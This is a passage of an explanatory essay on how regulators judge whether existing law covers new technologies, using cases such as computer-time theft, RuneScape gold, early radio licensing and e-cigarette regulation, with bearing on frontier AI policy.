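# When regulators correctly judge that old rules cover a new technology: the historical evidence and its bearing on frontier AI

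## What it means for old rules to cover a new technology

When a new technology appears, officials have to decide whether laws written for older technologies are enough to govern it or whether it needs laws of its own. An adequacy judgment is an official's or agency's stated view that existing law is enough. American officials have made such judgments about radio, genetically modified crops, civilian drones and financial derivatives, and more recently about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Some of these judgments lasted for decades, while others failed in court or after a disaster.

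Regulators can be wrong to judge that old rules cover a new technology even when the wording of a statute applies to it. The statute may impose the wrong duties on the technology's maker, or the right duties in a form that no one can check.

### Statutes, rules, guidance and enforcement

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, Congress often writes statutes in general terms and gives an agency the power to fill in the details with regulations, also called rules. The Congressional Research Service explains in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* that these rules can carry the force of law and that agencies must follow a prescribed procedure to issue them. Agencies usually have to publish a draft and consider the public's comments.

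Guidance is weaker. An agency uses it to explain how it reads a statute or regulation, or to state a policy, such as which violations it plans to pursue first. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* calls the first kind interpretive rules and the second general statements of policy. Agencies can issue guidance much faster because it does not require a comment period. But general statements of policy bind nobody, and the Congressional Research Service also reports critics' complaints that agencies use them to change the law in practice without saying so.

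In an enforcement action, an agency or prosecutor alleges that a particular person or company broke the law and asks for a penalty or an order to stop. The result binds only the parties, though a court's ruling in the case may settle what the statute means for everyone else.

For example, a statute might direct an agency to keep unsafe cars off the road, and a rule under that statute might require brake controls within the driver's reach. The agency might issue guidance explaining how it reads the word "driver" for a car that drives itself. It might grant one manufacturer an exemption, which is permission to depart from a rule, given case by case or to a whole class. It might also bring an enforcement action against another manufacturer that ignored the rule.

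Agencies usually decide first what a statute covers, but courts have the final say unless the legislature changes the text. For four decades, American courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Lawyers called this *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Congressional Research Service summarises in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024), an appeals court had found the statute ambiguous but upheld a National Marine Fisheries Service rule because the agency's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority.

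An older standard known as *Skidmore* still lets judges learn from an agency's reasoning, and a Cato Institute article argues that the end of *Chevron* may therefore matter less than many people believe. But adequacy judgments now face a stricter test in court. An agency writing a rule for a new product in 2026 needs the reading of its statute that judges think best, whereas in 1995 it needed only a reasonable one.

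### Theft law and the computer

The law of theft is much older than the computer, but it could mostly be applied to computers without trouble. There was little doubt from the start that taking someone else's computer was theft, as the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observed in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003). The difficulty was in applying the law to what computers do.

In the early 1970s Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, needed the university's computer for a dissertation. Lund's adviser had neglected to arrange access, and Lund used the computer anyway. Several departments complained of unauthorised charges to their accounts. An investigator then recovered seven keys to other people's computer-centre mailboxes, one of them hidden in Lund's sock. The centre's director estimated that Lund had used as much as $26,384.16 of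 computer time. The trial court convicted Lund of grand larceny and gave Lund a suspended two-year sentence.

The Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the conviction in *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977). Larceny of this kind meant taking and carrying away "goods and chattels" worth at least $100, and courts must read criminal statutes strictly. Computer time did not fit that definition because it cannot be carried away. Prosecutors argued that the print-outs were worth what it had cost to produce them. The judges disagreed because the director had testified that they were worth no more than scrap paper.

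So larceny law covered the machine, the punched cards and the paper, but not the computer time and services, which were the only thing of value Lund had taken. In the criminal law, at least, this was a gap, meaning a harm that no existing rule controls, even where some law applies to the technology. Virginia closed the gap quickly. A 1978 statute made computer time and services property, and a fuller Computer Crimes Act followed in 1984, according to Virginia CLE's *Virginia Business Torts* (2019). In a later opinion, Virginia judges described the 1978 statute as a direct response to *Lund*.

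Courts elsewhere drew the line differently. An English court held in *Oxford v Moss* (1978) that a student who had obtained a draft exam paper had not stolen the information in it, because information is not property under the law of theft. New Zealand's Supreme Court later held that digital files are property under that country's Crimes Act. *Digital Files under the Criminal Law* (2017) discusses that ruling.

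In *R v Lakeman*, prosecutors accuse a former developer of the online game Old School RuneScape of taking 705 billion virtual "gold pieces" from 68 players' accounts and selling them for £543,123. The Crown Court ruled that the gold was not property under the Theft Act 1968, partly, as TechnoLlama's *If Runescape gold is property* (2026) recounts, because it resembled the pure information in *Oxford v Moss*. The Court of Appeal disagreed in January 2026. It reasoned that the Act's phrase "other intangible property" is very wide, and that a player who loses gold no longer has it, whereas a person whose knowledge is copied still does. The Supreme Court then refused permission to appeal, as the law firm Wiggin reports in *From loot to litigation*. The 1968 Act therefore covered something its drafters could hardly have pictured, though this became clear only on appeal.

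### Four tests

The view that existing law is enough combines at least four claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

An existing law reaches a new technology if its words, as courts read them, include that technology. Virginia's larceny statute did not reach computer time, but the Theft Act reached game gold.

A law fits a new technology if its triggers and duties control the harm and the people it regulates can comply in practice. The US Stored Communications Act clearly covered email. It required a warrant for unread messages stored on a server for less than 180 days, but let investigators obtain older ones with an administrative subpoena, which is easier to get. As the law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard explain in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), this made sense when people downloaded their mail and deleted it from the server. Storage then became cheaper, people left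 years of mail on the server, and the warrant requirement no longer protected most of it. A law can also fit badly because its duties are pointless or impossible to meet. A rule that makes truck drivers rest for ten hours a day does little good in a truck without a driver, and the US rules that applied to civilian drones assumed a pilot on board.

Visibility is whether the regulator can get the information it needs to notice harm building up. A ban on performance-enhancing drugs in sport covers a new drug and imposes the right duty, which is not to take it. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) cites the argument that such a ban is close to useless if no laboratory can detect the drug. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had a related difficulty with over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that firms trade privately instead of on an exchange.

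Enforcement capacity means that some body has the mandate, staff and remedies to act before most of the harm is done. Everyone could see that people were copying music over the internet, and copyright law forbade much of it, but the law was hard to enforce against millions of listeners. Bennett Moses noted that by 2003 some commentators wanted legal protection for technical locks on copying, while others wanted to replace copyright with a different way of paying authors.

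The US Congress considered visibility and enforcement together when it took up railway rates in the 1880s. It could have let customers sue over unfair prices, but it doubted that general courts, working one case at a time, had the competence or speed to keep up with the industry. Congress could not monitor rates continuously itself, so in 1887 it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to do so. Crootof and Ard use this episode to show how old institutions, as well as old rules, can fall short.

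A judgment that existing law is adequate is sound only if the law passes all four tests. Officials who announce that existing law covers a technology have often checked only its reach, which a lawyer can assess from the text and the case reports. The other three tests depend on facts about an industry and an agency, and those facts may not exist yet.

### How legal scholars classify the same problems

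Bennett Moses identifies four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change:

- **The need for special laws.** People may want to ban, restrict or encourage something that nobody could do before, such as fertilising an egg outside the body.
- **Uncertainty.** It may be unclear how existing rules apply. In *Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee divorce case, the trial judge treated a couple's frozen embryos as children and gave the wife custody. The state's supreme court eventually decided that they were neither persons nor property.
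- **Over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness.** A rule may catch new conduct that has nothing to do with its purpose, or miss conduct that does. Bennett Moses calls this a problem of targeting.
- **Obsolescence.** The conduct that a rule governs may die out, the facts that justified the rule may change, or enforcement may become too expensive.

An 1872 California statute illustrates the change of facts. It presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent, and it allowed no evidence to the contrary. This was a tolerable shortcut until blood tests could exclude a man as the father. California changed the rule in 1980, roughly half a century after courts began seeing such tests in paternity suits.

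Crootof and Ard sort the difficulties by the question a lawyer has to answer. Application uncertainties are about what the law is, normative uncertainties are about whether the law as applied still serves its purpose, and institutional uncertainties are about who should decide. Their example is whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies to a self-driving car on a highway. Perhaps it should not if the limit exists because people react slowly, but it should if the limit exists to cut pollution. Courts could extend the limit to the car, but they lack a legislature's general power to make law. Legislatures lack an agency's expertise, and a road-safety agency may know little about robots.

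Crootof and Ard use "gap" to mean a situation in which it is unclear whether any existing law applies. The definition used for *Lund* above is broader because it includes harms that go uncontrolled even though a law clearly applies.

The test of reach corresponds closely to Bennett Moses's category of uncertainty and to Crootof and Ard's application uncertainties. The test of fit covers her targeting problem, her cases of rules made obsolete because conduct has disappeared or facts have changed, and most of Crootof and Ard's normative uncertainties. Neither scheme has an exact counterpart to the tests of visibility and enforcement capacity. Bennett Moses places costly enforcement under obsolescence, while Crootof and Ard treat under-enforcement as a form of under-inclusion and discuss regulators' shortcomings under institutional uncertainty. Visibility and enforcement capacity are worth separating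 because they call for different remedies. A regulator that cannot see a harm needs reporting duties or inspections, while one that sees it but cannot act needs staff, powers or a clearer mandate. The need for special laws is less a test in itself than a possible consequence of failing one of these tests.

### Scoring an adequacy judgment

An adequacy judgment is partly a prediction, so later events can count for or against it. It held if courts accepted it and, within about ten years, there was no serious uncontrolled harm and the law was not replaced. It held with amendment if the old law remained the base but needed targeted changes. It failed if courts rejected it, serious harm followed, or a new law replaced the old one. If nobody brought a case, the score depends only on harm and replacement.

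We score the judgment that an old statute covers a new technology, not whether the statute survives. Virginia's prosecutors judged that larceny law covered computer time. That judgment counts as a failure because the state's highest court rejected it, even though the legislature kept larceny law and only added to it. The prosecutors in *Lakeman* have met the first condition, but ten years have not yet passed.

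An employment law case shows how the rule applies to a federal agency. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to discriminate because of disability. In a 1995 compliance manual, which did not bind the courts, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said the Act also protected healthy people whose genes put them at risk of a later disease. The Supreme Court later read the Act's definition of disability as covering only impairments that affect a person now. Bennett Moses takes this as an implicit rejection of the Commission's view. Congress passed a separate statute, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, in 2008. The Commission's judgment therefore failed on the question of the Act's reach.

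Ten years is a rough choice of window, but it is long enough to catch a law that technology overtakes quickly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to secure royalties on digital copying. It had tapes in mind and excluded computer hard drives, and Crootof and Ard estimate that MP3 players made the Act obsolete in less than six years. A ten-year window misses slower change, however. In 1842 an American court held that a railway worker bore the risk of accidents on the job, partly because it reasoned that workers were well placed to prevent them. That rule would have easily passed a ten-year test. Air brakes and automatic couplers later made the companies better placed to prevent accidents, yet by Bennett Moses's figures only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes in 1890. Congress intervened in 1893.

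The scores also have a selection problem, because people remember the law's failures better than its successes. Crootof and Ard argue that most existing law works for most new technology most of the time, and that this quiet influence is easy to overlook beside the cases that make headlines. Inventions that required no change in the law, such as Bennett Moses's example of the electric can opener, don't get legal histories. A set of famous cases will therefore contain too many failures. These cases can help show how judgments fail, but their failure rate is a poor guide to the odds for the next technology.

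A new statute is also an imperfect sign of a gap in the old rules. Legislatures usually act when events and interest groups push them, as Bennett Moses pointed out in 2003, and a small, active group can get a law that a large, passive majority never asked for. The same politics can leave a gap without a new statute when a technology does a little harm to each of many people, because none of them may have enough at stake to organise and nobody with influence complains. The criterion of serious uncontrolled harm is meant to identify such cases, but someone has to measure the harm first.

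No one knows what would have happened under other rules. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers expected weather modification to arrive soon and proposed entirely new legal regimes for it. Governments that waited look wise because the technology never materialised, but that also means their caution about new law was never tested. Similarly, an industry may stay safe under old rules because the rules work, because its engineers are careful, or because it has been lucky so far.

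### Two ways of being wrong

An official can wrongly judge old law to be adequate or inadequate. The first mistake leaves a harm uncontrolled and can become expensive to correct over time. Crootof and Ard give the example of household appliances and voting machines that were sold without cybersecurity rules. Many are now vulnerable to hackers, and their owners are unwilling to pay for replacements. The second mistake produces an unnecessary statute. Legislators spend time on it that they could have spent on other work, companies pay to comply, and some useful products may never appear.

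The scoring rule is much better at detecting the first mistake, because uncontrolled harm leaves victims and sometimes leads to an official inquiry, while a product that a needless law kept off the market leaves almost no trace. The rule also counts a new regime as evidence that the earlier judgment of adequacy failed, even if the legislature passed it because it wrongly found the old law inadequate. The best check is whether anyone tried to use the old law against the harm before the new statute passed, and what stopped them. In Virginia, for example, prosecutors tried the old law on Lund and lost.

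## Arguments for relying on existing law and for writing new law

Legal scholars have argued for decades about which of these two mistakes is worse. Those who favor relying on existing law mostly fear needless statutes, because they think legislators understand new technology poorly and rarely repeal what they pass. Those who want new law fear that a harm will be expensive to control by the time it is obvious.

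### The case for existing law

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject was hardly worth teaching. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, he noted that many court cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. He argued that a course on "the law of the horse" would still be shallow, and that students would learn more from general courses on property, contracts and torts. He wanted lawyers to treat computers the same way, by getting the general law of intellectual property right and then applying it to networks.

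The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes a much broader version of the argument, with four main premises, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

One argument for relying on existing law is that general rules are both stable and adaptable. People must take reasonable care not to injure others, whether they own a haystack or an elevator. Similarly, defamation law covers damaging falsehoods published by someone at fault, and it has never required that a person compose the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a phone book misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", and libel law covered the mistake. Dickinson concludes that it can cover a chatbot's false statements too.

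Self-driving cars are harder, as Dickinson admits, because sometimes nobody can say why the car swerved. Courts have some practice with opaque software. When Toyota drivers sued over cars that accelerated on their own, a federal judge let the litigation proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise bug. But courts could still leave the loss with the victim, presume that the manufacturer was careless, or make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, so the victim and the manufacturer may know that existing law covers a crash without knowing who will pay.

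The law professor Lawrence Lessig had already answered Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Lessig argued that an old rule can cover a new technology but work less well there, because behaviour also depends on social norms, prices and the design of the places where people act. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop because the clerk can see who is a child. Website operators in the 1990s could not, so the same ban was much less effective online. To get the old result, legislators would have had to change the design of the internet, for instance by making sites check ages.

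Defenders of existing law also distrust forecasts. Easterbrook thought lawyers' predictions about technology were likely to be false. Dickinson, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, adds that the knowledge needed to write a good rule is scattered among millions of people, and that some of it does not exist until those people make choices. After a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so Dickinson doubts that legislators can write wise rules for generative AI.

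Dickinson cites early elevator laws as a cautionary example. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. However, some early statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are easier to defend. Judges also have limited knowledge, since they see mainly the facts that the two sides in a lawsuit present.

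The third premise is that early statutes entrench incumbents. Large companies have more money and more reason to shape a rule than the public does, and they can afford to comply with it more easily than smaller competitors can. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages, much the kind of rule Lessig had in mind. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

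Finally, courts can extend old principles case by case, without anyone having to predict the next invention. In *Major Technological Questions*, law professors Abramowicz and Duffy (2024) share Dickinson's worry about premature regulation but dispute this premise. They borrow from the major questions doctrine, under which courts require fairly clear statutory text before finding that an agency has power over an issue of great economic and political importance. Abramowicz and Duffy want similar caution whenever someone invokes an old statute or precedent against a major new technology. If the legislature never considered the technology, they would usually let it develop, partly so that legislators can learn from its use. Judges who took this advice would reject many adequacy judgments, and some harms would then have no rule until a legislature acted.

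### The case for new law

David Collingridge described the central difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, regulators can easily change its course but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built their businesses and habits around it, and change is slow and expensive. The dilemma does not by itself favour early statutes, because a bad statute can also become hard to change. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

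Supporters of new law emphasise the second half of the dilemma, that while an agency waits, the business model it may later want to change becomes harder to change. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) cites research on companies that exploit this delay by denying that the old rules apply to them, growing quickly, and then fighting to shape the new ones. When local governments in Tennessee began enforcing their room-rental rules against Airbnb, the company lobbied for a state bill to override those rules. The bill failed after community groups and the hotel industry objected.

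Agencies that are unsure what to do often issue guidance or warnings in the meantime. The law professor Tim Wu defended this practice in *Agency Threats* (2011). He used "threat" to mean an informal warning that a company may face a rule or an enforcement action if it continues what it is doing. Wu argued that threats suit a fast-changing industry because a formal rule takes years to write and may rest on outdated facts by the time it takes effect. An agency that has misjudged the industry can easily drop a threat.

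Nathan Cortez disagreed in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), drawing on the US Food and Drug Administration's long reliance on informal policy for medical software. Cortez accepted that threats can help briefly but warned that they tend to become permanent. Companies get used to a weak policy that no court can enforce, and the agency loses interest in writing a stronger one. Cortez preferred binding rules, with expiry dates if the agency worries about acting too early.

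Dickinson, who wants fewer rules, also objects to informal guidance, because agencies use it to avoid the public procedure for making law. Wu's argument has probably also weakened since *Loper Bright*. A threat works only if the company believes the agency could carry it out, and a company that disputes the agency's reading of a statute now has a better chance of persuading a judge.

Cortez also argued that once a weak policy is established, it usually takes a disaster or some other large failure to change it. The public then bears both the harm itself and the burden of a statute that legislators write in a hurry. But legislatures sometimes act without a disaster, as Congress did for American car dealers in 1956.

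### From the Model T to Airbnb

In the early 1900s Ford needed a national network to sell and repair its cars. It signed contracts with independent dealers, which was cheaper than opening its own shops. After the dealers had invested heavily, Ford made demands that went beyond the contracts and threatened to end the contracts within ninety days if the dealers refused. Contract law covered these agreements, but it rested on the assumption that the two sides had roughly equal power, and it did little to protect a dealer's investment. In 1956 Congress passed a statute that let dealers sue manufacturers for ending a contract in bad faith. Most states went further and restricted manufacturers from selling cars directly to the public, so that they could not undercut their own dealers.

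Decades later these laws hindered Tesla, which had no dealers for them to protect and wanted to sell its electric cars directly to customers. In 2016 several states, including Michigan and Texas, still banned it from doing so. Biber and colleagues use the episode to show that old law can fail and that the statute written to fix it can then block a later business model. They describe a similar course in electricity. Private power companies accepted state price regulation in the early twentieth century, partly to avoid city takeovers, and in return received legal monopolies that lasted about fifty years. After Congress forced utilities to buy power from independent producers, some of those producers turned out to be cheaper.

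Biber and colleagues sort the mismatches between old rules and new businesses into four kinds:

| Mismatch | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End-run | A company says its business is too different for the old rules, though it may cause the same harms | Uber and taxi regulation |
| Exemption | A business clearly fits an exception that legislators wrote for a much smaller activity | Airbnb hosts and housing discrimination law |
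| Gap | No existing regime addresses the problem, or only a strained reading would | Ford's dealers |
| Solution | Old rules obstruct a business that reduces the harm they were meant to control | Rooftop solar power |

They advise regulators to treat old and new businesses alike unless safety or another public interest justifies different treatment. Regulators should apply the old rules to the newcomer if they can and write new ones if they can't. Tennessee's attorney general applied existing law in 2015, concluding that Airbnb hosts were running "hotels" for purposes of the occupancy tax.

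The two main histories have the same selection problem as other sets of famous cases, though the study also mentions innovations that caused hardly any legal trouble. For example, no one made a serious effort to regulate Netflix as it put video rental shops out of business, and the Swiffer mop caused no policy battle.

### California's argument from history

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety and asked three academic leaders for advice on what to do instead. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which argues partly from historical cases. They looked for moments when different regulation could have changed the outcome.

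Bommasani and colleagues give internet security as an example of a missed opportunity. Researchers were warning about insecure computer systems by the 1970s, when the network served a small and trusting community. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the conviction did not fix the weaknesses the program had exploited. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that when legislators do not act, courts become the default regulator and deal with problems piecemeal. However, the Act was only two years old when Morris released the program, so the episode also shows that a new law can leave the underlying problem unsolved if it targets the wrong thing.

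Their other two main cases involve companies that hid information. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while publicly casting doubt on the evidence, and oil companies did much the same with their own climate projections. The tobacco case complicates both sides' arguments. Delay was disastrous, but, close to what Dickinson would predict, the companies also successfully lobbied for a mild one-sentence warning on cigarette packets, and the weak federal rules then overrode stronger efforts by the states.

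Bommasani and colleagues add three examples that turned out better: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. Building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair, yet builders still put up houses every day. These examples count against the view that specific rules always stifle an industry, although people understood stairs long before anyone standardised them.

The authors take no position on any particular bill. They favour protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of harm and making AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, and they say that regulators might handle some of the problems this uncovers with their existing powers. Such rules partly resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because they help regulators learn about a harm sooner without deciding in advance how to control it.

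### A simple cost comparison

Suppose that officials can either legislate now or rely on the old law until someone corrects the mistake, if there is one. Relying on the old law is cheaper when

p × h × t × s < k

Here p is the chance that the adequacy judgment is wrong, h is the yearly harm if it is, t is the number of years until the error is corrected, and s is the share of that harm that a new statute would prevent. The cost of legislating now, k, includes compliance costs and the value of any useful products that the statute keeps off the market.

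If p is 0.3, h is $2 billion, t is five years and s is 0.5 (all invented numbers), their product is $1.5 billion. Officials should then write a new statute if it would cost less than $1.5 billion, and otherwise rely on the old law.

Much of the dispute is about the size of these terms. Dickinson thinks k is large and s is small, because legislators write poor rules. Cortez's argument implies a large t. The figure would fall to $0.6 billion if either correction took two years instead of five or the statute prevented only a fifth of the harm. Collingridge argues that p and h are hardest to estimate just when legislating would do the most good, so officials have to rely on whatever warning signs they can see.

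The formula leaves out the fact that harm usually grows as a technology spreads. If harm began at $0.5 billion a year and doubled every year, the five-year total would be $15.5 billion and the formula would give about $2.3 billion, even though harm in the first year was low. The formula also leaves out the chance that officials who wait will have to pay for a statute later. If a statute costs $2 billion whenever they pass it, waiting has an expected cost of $1.5 billion in harm plus 0.3 × $2 billion for the later statute, or $2.1 billion in total, which is slightly more than legislating at once. However, the later statute may be better, because legislators will know more when they write it.

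The comparison changes most when the harm cannot be undone, as with mass deaths. The total loss then replaces h × t, because there is no correction to wait for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss would be worth $200 billion, that it has a 2 per cent chance of happening and that a statute would halve that chance. The expected saving from the statute is $2 billion, more than in the first example, even though the old law is very likely to be adequate. If the chance is only 0.2 per cent, the saving falls to $200 million. The decision may therefore depend on a small probability that nobody can measure from experience, because the harm has never happened.

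Irreversible harm also weakens the case for leaving matters to the courts. Lawsuits for negligence or defamation mostly compensate people after an injury. The threat of damages can make a company more careful beforehand, but it works less well when the possible loss far exceeds the company's assets.

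## Whether the old statute reaches the new thing: radio, e-cigarettes and AI-generated calls

Of the four tests, reach is the one courts settle most directly. They often have to decide both whether the statute's words cover the new technology and whether they give the agency the particular power it wants to use. In the early years of American broadcasting, the government was right that the existing statute covered radio broadcasting but wrong that it granted the power the government wanted to use.

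### Broadcasting under a law written for ships

When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, radio mostly meant ships and shore stations exchanging Morse code. The Act, which Kahn (1984) reprints in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Congress also wrote nineteen regulations into the statute, covering distress calls, wavelengths and the secrecy of messages.

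Commercial broadcasting is usually dated to November 2, 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA read out election results (Federal Judicial Center, *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*). Herbert Hoover became Secretary of Commerce the next year and soon had more broadcasters than wavelengths. He did not think the Act was good enough in the long run, and everyone at a national radio conference he called in 1922 agreed that it was inadequate. In the meantime, his department acted as if the Act let it refuse licences and assign each station a wavelength and hours. This section scores that working assumption as the adequacy judgment.

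It had a weak basis from the start. In October 1912, ten weeks after the Act passed, the Attorney General advised that the Secretary had no general power to regulate radio and could only apply the rules Congress had written. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923). Hoover had refused a new licence to Intercity, which sent wireless telegrams from New York, because he could not find a wavelength it could use without interfering with other stations. The judges ordered him to issue one. They relied partly on a House committee report that compared radio licences to the papers the government issued to 25,000 merchant ships, which served mainly as a register. They let the Secretary choose only which wavelength would cause the least interference.

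Hoover took this as permission to assign wavelengths and opened many more of them to broadcasters, who mostly cooperated. When the Los Angeles evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson let her station drift off its frequency, the department shut it down. *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90* (Hazlett, 2017) quotes the telegram she then sent Hoover, telling him not to expect the Almighty to "abide by your wave length nonsense". She later returned to her assigned frequency. Because the arrangement worked, Congress felt little pressure to act. In his memoirs, quoted by the Hoover Institution, Hoover blamed the success of this voluntary system for some of his trouble in getting a new law.

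By November 1925 stations had crowded all 89 broadcasting frequencies, and Hoover stopped licensing new stations. The Zenith Radio Corporation's licence let it broadcast from Mount Prospect, Illinois, for two hours on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. That December Zenith broadcast at other hours, on a wavelength that the department had left to Canada. The government prosecuted and lost. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), a federal judge in Illinois held that Hoover could not add to Congress's regulations. The judge found the Act at best ambiguous about hours and would not read an ambiguity in a way that created a crime. He also asked what standard Congress had given Hoover for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric.

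Hoover then asked the Justice Department what powers he had. William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, replied on July 8, 1926 that the Act's language was broad enough to cover voice as well as telegraphy, so every broadcaster needed a licence. But Hoover had to grant a licence to any qualified applicant, and he could not generally fix a station's hours or power, or stop it from moving to another wavelength outside the government's band. Donovan suggested new legislation. The next day Hoover gave up trying to regulate radio and asked stations to regulate themselves.

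Almost 200 new radio stations had gone on the air by February 1927, while existing ones changed frequencies and raised their power. Listeners often heard several stations at once. The House and Senate had each passed a radio bill by early July 1926 but adjourned without reconciling them. The Radio Act of 1927, which President Coolidge signed on February 23, created a Federal Radio Commission. The commission could assign wavelengths, power and hours as "public convenience, interest, or necessity" required.

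Hazlett, an economist, disputes the usual lesson that the old law led to chaos that only a commission could end. He argues that Commerce had kept order by protecting whoever used a frequency first, and that what Hoover lacked was control over who broadcast and what they said. Hoover also chose not to appeal the *Zenith* ruling. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected an established station's frequency by treating it somewhat like homesteaded land, so judges might have restored order case by case. Congress prevented this a month later by making licensees waive any claim to own a wavelength. The new commission soon forced about 200 stations off the air, and Hazlett notes that most were non-profit.

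This is a good reason to doubt that Congress chose the best remedy, but the department's judgment still failed, because the courts rejected it and Congress replaced the Act.

### E-cigarettes as drugs, then as tobacco

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices under a 1938 statute that defines drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine affects the body, but for decades the FDA told Congress that it had no authority over tobacco sold without health claims. In 1996 it reversed this position and issued rules for cigarettes.

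The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's new reading by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The 1938 statute allowed the FDA to approve only products that were safe and effective for their intended use. The agency had itself documented that tobacco was neither safe nor likely to become safe, so it would have had to ban cigarettes. But Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco since 1965, all on the assumption that it would stay on sale. The majority concluded that cigarettes "simply do not fit" the 1938 statute, and treated this as evidence that the statute did not cover them. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA separate powers over tobacco products in the Tobacco Control Act.

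E-cigarettes, which vaporise liquid nicotine without burning anything, had reached American shops by then. In April 2009, two months before the new Act, the FDA stopped a shipment from the importer NJOY at the border because it appeared to contain unapproved combinations of a drug and a device. NJOY went to court and argued that it sold a smoking product and made no medical claims.

NJOY won in the D.C. Circuit's *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010). Two of the three judges read *Brown & Williamson* as excluding from drug law every tobacco product sold without health claims, including liquid nicotine made from tobacco. The FDA pointed out that in 1987 it had issued a warning against a very similar product, the Favor Smokeless Cigarette. The judges gave this little weight because nobody had challenged the warning in court, which had left the FDA's authority over such products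 untested for years.

The third judge, Merrick Garland, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought e-cigarettes did not raise the problem that had decided *Brown & Williamson*, because they contain no tobacco and the FDA had already approved nicotine gum and patches. He ruled for NJOY because the 2009 Act covered anything "made or derived from tobacco". Garland added that *Chevron* might have required him to accept a contrary reading from the FDA if that reading had the force of law, but the agency had offered only its lawyers' briefs and an order from before the Act. He left open what he would do if the agency wrote a regulation.

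The full court refused to rehear *Sottera* in January 2011, and the FDA decided to use tobacco law instead. The D.C. Circuit had not worried much about the public-health consequences of its ruling because the agency had this alternative. But the 2009 Act applied automatically only to cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. The FDA had to add other products by regulation, and it did not finish the rule for e-cigarettes until May 2016.

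The federal government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks high-school students whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days:

| Year | Students answering yes | Federal rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | Drug law ruled out, no tobacco rule yet |
| 2015 | 16.0% | Tobacco rule proposed but not final |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Rule takes effect in August |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Rule in force, product reviews postponed |
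| 2024 | 7.8% | FDA refusing most applications for flavoured products |

E-cigarette use rose about tenfold in the years without a rule. Smoking fell over the same period, from about 16 to 9 per cent of high-school students, so the net harm is harder to judge than it appears from the table. E-cigarette use peaked in 2019, when the FDA already had clear authority, so the statute's reach cannot explain the peak. But in 2017 the agency had given manufacturers until 2022 to apply for permission to stay on the market, and a federal court ordered it to move faster.

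Some manufacturers switched to nicotine made in a laboratory, which was not "derived from tobacco" as the 2009 Act required, and Congress amended the definition in 2022 to cover nicotine from any source. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the e-cigarette companies did not deny that the tobacco statute covered them. They complained that the FDA had misled them about the evidence it wanted in their applications for flavoured liquids. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that complaint and sent one issue back to the lower court.

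The FDA's judgment that drug law covered e-cigarettes failed. Its later judgment that tobacco law could cover them held with amendment on the question of reach, but it failed overall if the 2019 peak counts as serious uncontrolled harm.

### When judges let an agency reuse an old statute

*Brown & Williamson* is hard to reconcile with *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Both statutes had broad definitions, and Congress had written neither with the new target in mind. Wallach's *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* (2013) explains the different outcomes by looking at Congress.

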